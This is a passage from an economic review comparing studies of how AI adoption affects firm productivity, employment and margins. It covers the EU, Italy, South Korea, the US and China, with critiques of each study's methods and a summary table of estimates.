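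The gain depends on finding work that the company currently does badly or not at all, so a retailer that already answers every customer question and writes full product descriptions should expect a smaller gain. Managers chose the seven workflows because they looked promising, so the results don't give an average for all of a retailer's work, and they are an even weaker guide to the gains at a bank or a steelmaker.

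The 51.6% figure is a poor guide to what a large company would gain from using the same tools, since large companies already employ people to write listings and analyse sales. But a large platform can gain by supplying the tools. A million subscribers would pay it almost RMB 1.2 billion a year, and it could also earn commission on their extra sales. This income would appear in its accounts even if its own staff gained nothing from AI.

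A large retailer could get much closer to measuring AI's effect on the whole company by keeping a small random group of customers away from all its AI tools for several years. The platform that Fang and colleagues studied had more than 60 AI applications by 2025, and such a group would show whether the gains from these applications add up, overlap or fade. The company would still have to subtract the cost of the tools, and the experiment would not measure how much business it would have lost to competitors if it had never adopted AI.

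## How the results compare across countries, company sizes and sectors

Outside the US and China, researchers mostly study AI adoption with surveys and official records, which cover unlisted firms as well as listed ones. Their estimates of the gain in output per worker range from nothing in South Korea to about 4% in the EU and 5% in Italy. Most of this variation seems to come from how the researchers defined AI, which firms they compared and what they adjusted for, rather than from differences between the economies.

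### European firms and their American lookalikes

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses a yearly survey of about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the US from 2019 to 2024. Managers said whether their business used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence", a category that included machine learning and software that automates routine office steps. Only about 4% of the firms using these technologies were listed, compared with 1% of the others.

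Adopters had about 16% higher revenue per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. After the researchers adjusted for each firm's assets, investment, profitability and debt a year earlier, the gap was 2.8%.

Better firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so the researchers built an instrument from the American firms. They matched each European firm with the five American firms in the same sector and size class that were most similar in investment per employee, whether they had issued shares or bonds, whether they had introduced new products or processes, and whether they tracked their performance against formal targets. If at least three of the five used AI, the researchers counted the European firm as an adopter, whether or not the European firm used AI itself. They argue that an American firm's decision can't be a response to events in Spain,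 for example. European firms counted as adopters in this way had 4.1% higher revenue per employee (with a 95% range of roughly 0.4% to 7.8%) and 3.4% higher value added per employee.

The instrument depends heavily on the European firms' own characteristics. Two Spanish machine makers of the same size get different instrument values only because they differ in the four characteristics. A firm that invests more, launches new products and tracks its targets would probably be more productive even without AI, and the regression does not adjust for new products or target-tracking.

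The 4.1% is also hard to interpret as the effect of adoption. If 45% of the firms counted as adopters really used AI, compared with 30% of the rest, AI would have to raise productivity by 27% (4.1 ÷ 0.15) to explain the whole gap. That is far too large to believe, so much of the 4.1% probably reflects the four characteristics. The plain estimate of 2.8% is easier to interpret, though it may still include an advantage that adopters had before they used AI.

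Aldasoro and colleagues found no significant effect on employment. They estimated a fall of 1.2%, with a 95% range from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 1%. The method could also miss job losses, because the regression has a separate constant for each size class, and the classes are based on the number of employees. A firm that cuts its staff from 260 to 240 moves from "large" to "medium", where it is one of the biggest firms, and the regression then compares it with other medium firms.

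The researchers conclude that AI raised productivity through "capital deepening", meaning more equipment and software for each worker. They infer this mainly from the lack of job losses, but the same pattern would appear if staff had simply become more efficient. Average pay was 3.3% higher at firms counted as adopters, almost the same as the gain in value added per employee. If AI caused both, workers and owners shared the gain roughly in proportion.

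### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 69% of firms used AI. Of the executives, 89% said AI had had no effect on sales per employee over the past three years, the period in which generative AI spread, and more than 90% said it had had no effect on employment.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. They expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so about half of the expected productivity gain would come from having fewer staff. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

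Executives who report no effect from AI may have missed a small gain. Sales per employee at most firms change by several per cent a year for other reasons, so half a percentage point from AI would be hard to notice.

Finance chiefs in the Richmond Fed's survey, by contrast, reported an average gain of 1.8% for 2025 alone. If only one firm in nine had gained anything, those firms would have needed an average gain of about 16% to produce that result. The two surveys cover different firms, but executives may also answer differently when asked for a number.

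### Italy: higher margins at firms that use AI

*The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) links a Bank of Italy survey from the third quarter of 2024 to company accounts and payroll records. The survey covered roughly 1,300 firms with at least 50 employees. About 11% said AI was important and they already used it, 28% planned to adopt it within two years, and 33% said it was not important to their business. The rest did not know or did not answer.

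The researchers compared the users with the firms that considered AI unimportant, before and after the start of 2023. Relative to those firms, the users' value added per employee rose by 5.2% and their EBITDA as a share of sales rose by 2.0 percentage points. Total employment did not change significantly, but the share of white-collar staff rose by 0.7 percentage points.

EBITDA per employee rose by 11.9%, while labour costs per employee did not change significantly. A 5.2% gain in value added per employee would produce roughly that rise in EBITDA if EBITDA was about 44% of value added and all of the gain went to the owners (5.2 ÷ 0.44 = 11.8). In the European result, by contrast, pay rose with productivity.

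The survey question gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so a factory with welding robots could count as an AI user. The survey also didn't ask when firms adopted AI. Ropele and Tagliabracci chose 2023 as the adoption date because other sources show that adoption sped up around then, but some of the firms may have used it for years.

The regression also holds each firm's current sales and number of employees constant. With both fixed, value added per employee can rise only if the firm spends less of its revenue on materials and outside services. The 5.2% therefore reflects a higher margin and excludes any gain from selling more per worker. Energy and material costs jumped in 2022 and later eased, and the regression adjusts for this only by four broad sectors. Firms with robots and cloud systems may have recovered faster from the cost shock for reasons unrelated to AI.

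The Italian users expected to raise their prices over the next year by 0.4 percentage points less than the other firms did. If they are passing on some of their savings, revenue-based measures of productivity will understate AI's effect.

### South Korea: a gap that closes

*How many Years Does It Take for AI Adopting Firms to Realize Productivity Effects?* (Nam, 2025; in the programme of the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting) uses a yearly government survey of South Korean firms, most with at least 50 employees. The survey covered 14,546 firms in 2023. The share using AI rose from 1.4% in 2017 to 6.4% in 2023, when those firms employed 23% of the workers.

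Adopters had about 14% higher value added per worker than other firms of similar age in the same industry and year. When Nam adjusted for size, equipment, intangible assets such as patents and software, exports and conglomerate membership, the gap fell to −0.4%, with a standard error of 2.1 points.

An event study produced similar results. Its estimates for the year of adoption and the years after range from −3.9% to +1.0%, and none differs significantly from zero. The standard errors are 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a gain of 2% or 3%.

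The choice of baseline also affects Nam's estimates, which all compare against the year before adoption, when adopters were unusually productive. In each earlier period, their productivity relative to other firms was 3.4–5.4% lower than in that year. Compared with those earlier periods, adopters were on average about 3% more productive after adoption. But most of the improvement came before they had AI, which suggests that firms adopted it when business was already going well.

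Firms that already used AI in 2017 also did not improve significantly more than non-adopters over the next six years. Their productivity grew by 5.6% more, with a standard error of 6.1 points, so this test provides little evidence either way.

Adopters' research spending rose for about two years and then returned to normal. They were more likely to start a new line of business only in the year of adoption and the year after. Nam suggests that many firms were experimenting and did not follow up with the investment that AI needs. The data include only one full year in which ChatGPT was available, so they mostly cover older kinds of AI.

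### Large, medium-sized and small companies

In Aldasoro and colleagues' data, the estimated gain in revenue per employee is 7.9% at firms with at least 250 employees and 4.0% at firms with 50–249. At smaller firms the estimates are negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The gap between large firms and those with 10–49 employees is statistically significant, but the gap between large and medium-sized firms could be due to chance.

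Fixed costs are a plausible reason. If connecting an AI system to a company's records costs $200,000, that is 0.2% of sales for a company with sales of $100 million and 4% for one with sales of $5 million. But large companies also have more managers, specialists and other software, and the matched comparisons of American companies can't separate the effects of these from the effect of AI.

Small firms can avoid much of the fixed cost if someone else builds the system. For example, the small online sellers described in the previous section rented tools that needed almost no preparation. The estimate of their gain is probably too high, however.

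Rice and Guerrini grouped their 1,296 listed adopters by total assets. After adoption, employment in the middle group grew 1.9 percentage points a year more slowly than at matched companies. The gap was 0.7 points for the smallest adopters and 0.5 points for the largest, and neither was significant. Rice and Guerrini suggest that large companies can absorb the adjustment without cutting staff.

The evidence that mid-sized companies are affected differently is weaker than the list of significant results suggests. If standard errors grow in the usual way as groups get smaller, the 1.4-point gap between the middle and largest groups has a standard error of about 0.65, which makes it barely significant. The evidence is weaker still because the researchers compared three groups and highlighted the one with the largest fall.

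The middle group also borrowed more, with debt rising by 2.9 percentage points as a share of assets, while its revenue growth fell by 1.8 points a year. Companies that borrow while their sales slow may be paying for new technology, or they may be in trouble and cutting costs, and we can't tell which from rising debt alone.

These results are compatible with the European ones because the two studies define "large" differently. The median adopter in Rice and Guerrini's panel has about 1,900 employees, so most companies in their small and middle groups would probably count as large in the European survey. Together, the studies suggest that firms with fewer than 50 employees gained little, but they don't show whether a company with 2,000 employees gains more than one with 50,000.

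Yotzov and colleagues found that executives at larger firms expected bigger productivity gains and bigger job cuts. But in the worldwide panel, hiring at the largest companies had barely slowed relative to matched companies. The two results could both be right, because the executives were forecasting the next three years.

### Technology companies and the rest

AI use among large US companies is concentrated in the technology sector. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, 62% of technology companies scored 4 or 5 in 2025, and they made up two-thirds of all the companies with those scores. Outside technology, the share of companies with the top score rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025. More than half of energy companies and almost half of utilities gave no evidence of using AI.

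A result for "companies that use AI" may therefore mostly describe software and chip makers. Rice and Guerrini tested this by estimating the results for US technology companies separately:

| Change in annual growth after adoption, percentage points | All adopters | US technology companies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.95 | −1.35 | −0.76 |
| Revenue | −1.14 | −2.39 | −0.69 |
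| Revenue per employee | −0.17 | −1.15 | +0.15 |

Employment growth also slowed significantly at companies other than US technology companies, but the fall in their revenue growth was not significant. The three columns imply that US technology companies have a weight of about 30% in the average and account for more than half of the revenue slowdown.

The end of the pandemic boom in technology could explain part of this. Matching companies within the same sector should remove the effects they share, but the companies that talked most about AI may also have grown most during the boom.

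Yu and colleagues seem to find the opposite for jobs, but they make a different comparison. In their study, technology companies with the highest AI score had 44% more staff than those with the lowest, after adjustment for permanent differences between companies. This measures how large a company was in the years when it used AI most, while Rice and Guerrini measure whether it then grew faster than a company with a similar history. A company that doubled its workforce, adopted AI and then slowed down would fit both results.

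Yu and colleagues' profit estimates for companies outside technology depend too heavily on a few companies, especially Moderna, to show whether AI raises profits more there than in technology, or to predict the gain for a bank or a supermarket. When they compare companies within the same industry and year, net margins at the top score are 2.6 points higher for technology companies and 15 points higher for others.

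What firms use AI for may matter as much as their sector. In South Korea, Nam found that firms using AI mainly for marketing strategy or organisational management had about 14% higher value added per worker than similar non-adopters, while firms using it mainly for product development were about 5% less productive. None of these differences was significant among the more productive half of firms, but selecting firms by productivity shrinks any productivity gap between adopters and non-adopters, which makes it harder to detect.

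*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni's paper for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, also reports the clearest link between AI and labour productivity in marketing and sales. Image recognition and process automation had the strongest links of any type of AI, but these technologies are mostly older than generative AI. The results are associations, and firms that automate their processes may also differ in many other ways.

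Executives in information and communications and in administrative support expected the largest productivity gains, while those in hotels, restaurants, wholesale and retail expected larger job cuts than average.

### Training, data and software

AI requires spending on data, software and training, which economists call complementary investment. Much of it is the hidden investment behind the productivity J-curve.

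Aldasoro and colleagues tested whether firms that invested more in areas such as software and training gained more from AI. For every extra 1% of its assets that a firm invested in software and data, the estimated gain in revenue per employee was 2.4 percentage points larger. The equivalent figure was 5.9 points for training and 0.7 points for buildings. Spending on machinery, research and reorganisation made no significant difference.

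The training result is too large to be a return on training alone. The invented company has $8 million in assets, so 1% is $80,000, or $800 for each of its 100 workers. A gain of 5.9% would add $590,000 to its revenue, and about $410,000 to its value added after paying for materials. Few companies would pass up a fivefold return within a year. Firms that spend heavily on training are probably better run, or are expanding, and the estimate includes the effects of those differences. The estimate also relies on the American lookalikes, with the problems described above.

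In Nam's Korean results, by contrast, AI was associated with higher productivity at firms with more equipment and buildings per worker, but firms with more software, patents and similar assets gained no more than others. Nam finds this puzzling and suggests that firms with stronger finances both buy more equipment and adopt AI. The Korean measure counts patents and licences together with software, so it could also miss the effect of software alone.

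There is stronger evidence that training gets employees to use AI. In the Danish survey described earlier, daily chatbot use was four times as common where employers encouraged it and provided tools and training. More use should lead to larger gains if the tools help, but no study tracking companies over time has yet shown how much of the difference between firms comes from training.

### The estimates side by side

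The table puts the main estimates next to each other. Standard errors are in brackets where the researchers report them.

| Country and study | Sample | Years | Kind of AI | Adoption measure | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Aldasoro and colleagues | About 12,000 firms a year, few listed | 2019–2024 | Big data analytics and AI | Survey, replaced by the use of AI at similar US firms | Revenue per employee | +4.1% (1.9) |
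| Italy, Ropele and Tagliabracci | About 1,300 firms with 50 or more staff | 2016–2024 | AI, cloud computing and robotics | Survey in 2024 | Value added per employee | +5.2% |
| South Korea, Nam | 14,546 firms in 2023 | 2017–2023 | AI of all kinds | Yearly government survey | Value added per worker | −0.4% (2.1) |
| US, UK, Germany and Australia, Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 firms | Three years to early 2026 | AI of all kinds | Executives' answers | Sales per employee | No effect at 89% of firms |
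| Worldwide, Rice and Guerrini | 1,296 listed adopters and their matches | 2010–2025 | AI of all kinds | Earnings calls | Growth of revenue per employee | −0.2 points a year (0.4) |
| US, Acharya and colleagues | 2,600 listed companies | 2011–2021 | Mostly machine learning | Installed software | TFP | About +8% to +10% |
| US, Yu and colleagues | 510 companies in the S&P 500 | 2016–2025 | AI of all kinds | Scores from annual reports | Revenue per employee | 0% to −9%, depending on score and sector |
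| China, Jian and colleagues | Listed companies | 2011–2023 | AI of all kinds | Composite score | TFP | +10.9% |

The outcomes are not interchangeable, and none of the rows measures generative AI alone.

### Methods, periods or economies?

The two US estimates in the table differ by more than the estimates for any two countries do. Both concern listed companies, but one is a gain of 8–10% and the other ranges from zero to a loss of 9%. Differences between national economies can't explain this gap, because both studies cover the US. The studies do differ in the years, technologies and outcomes they cover.

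The EU and South Korea offer a closer comparison, because both studies report results with few and with many adjustments. These figures use what firms actually told the survey, without the American lookalikes:

| Gap between adopters and others | EU | South Korea | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few adjustments | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7 points |
| Many adjustments | 2.8% | −0.4% | 3.2 points |

The percentages are differences in logarithms, which are slightly smaller than ordinary percentages at this size. Adding adjustments changes each country's estimate by 13–14 points. The two countries' estimates differ by about 3 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the difference could be chance. It may also come from the studies' methods, since their adjustments are not identical and one uses revenue while the other uses value added.

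The published results for the EU (4.1%) and South Korea (−0.4%) differ by 4.5 points. The switch to American lookalikes accounts for 1.3 points of that gap, and the other 3.2 points are the statistically uncertain difference in the table.

The results also depend on the year of the data. In South Korea, the gap in value added per worker between adopters and other firms, before adjusting for size and other characteristics, was about 3% in 2017, 21% in 2019 and 11% in 2023. The early adopters were unusually productive, and more ordinary firms followed. In 2023, only 52% of first-time adopters were above their industry's median productivity, down from a peak of 64%. Comparing one country's data from 2019 with another's from 2023 could therefore show a 10-point difference even if the two economies were identical.

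Even estimates of AI adoption depend on what the survey asks. Ropele and Tagliabracci cite official EU figures showing that 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024. In the survey that Aldasoro and colleagues used, 24% of small firms and 45% of large ones used big data analytics or AI. Both surveys cover EU firms, though they weight them differently.

Rice and Guerrini report that about 86% of listed companies in China had become lasting adopters by the end of 2025, compared with 53% in the UK, 43% in the US and 32% in continental Europe. Yet in their breakdown by sector, only 41% of Chinese technology companies count as adopters. The country figures probably cover only companies still holding earnings calls at the end of 2025, while the sector figures cover every company that ever appeared in the data. The Chinese companies in a worldwide collection of earnings calls are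 unlikely to be typical of the more than 5,000 listed on the mainland.

British results depend on whether firms or industries are compared. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge University found that the distribution of productivity was almost the same among firms with and without AI. Batten (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, compared industries and found some indication that AI was contributing to productivity growth. These findings can both be true if AI spreads fastest in industries where productivity was already growing.

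Some differences between economies are probably real. Executives in four countries answered the same question about how much AI would raise productivity over three years, and the Americans expected the largest gain, 2.25%. They may have good reasons to be more optimistic, such as cheaper capital or a larger technology sector. Aldasoro and colleagues found that adoption was lower in EU countries with less developed financial markets.

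The researchers found no sign that AI's effect on employment depended on how strictly a country protects workers from dismissal. Dismissal rules are the kind most likely to make AI's effects differ across Europe, but the estimates of job losses are too imprecise to show whether they do.

A country's mix of firm sizes could matter more. If the European estimates by size are correct, large firms gain 7.9%, medium-sized firms gain 4.0% and small firms lose 4.1%. A country with 60% of its workers in large firms and 20% in each of the other groups would then gain 4.7% on average. One with 30% in large firms, 30% in medium-sized firms and 40% in small firms would gain 1.9%, even though AI worked equally well in both countries for firms of the same size. This difference should mostly disappear in a comparison of listed companies, since few of them are small.

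Rice and Guerrini's panel is the best existing source for a fair comparison of listed companies, because it applies one adoption measure and one method to companies from more than 90 countries. But it would detect only large differences between countries. The standard error for growth in revenue per employee is 0.44 points with 1,296 adopters. For a country with 100 adopters, it would be about 1.6 points, so that country's companies would need to gain or lose about 3 points a year for the result to be distinguishable from zero. Two such countries would have to differ by more than 4 points a year for the difference between them to be distinguishable from zero.
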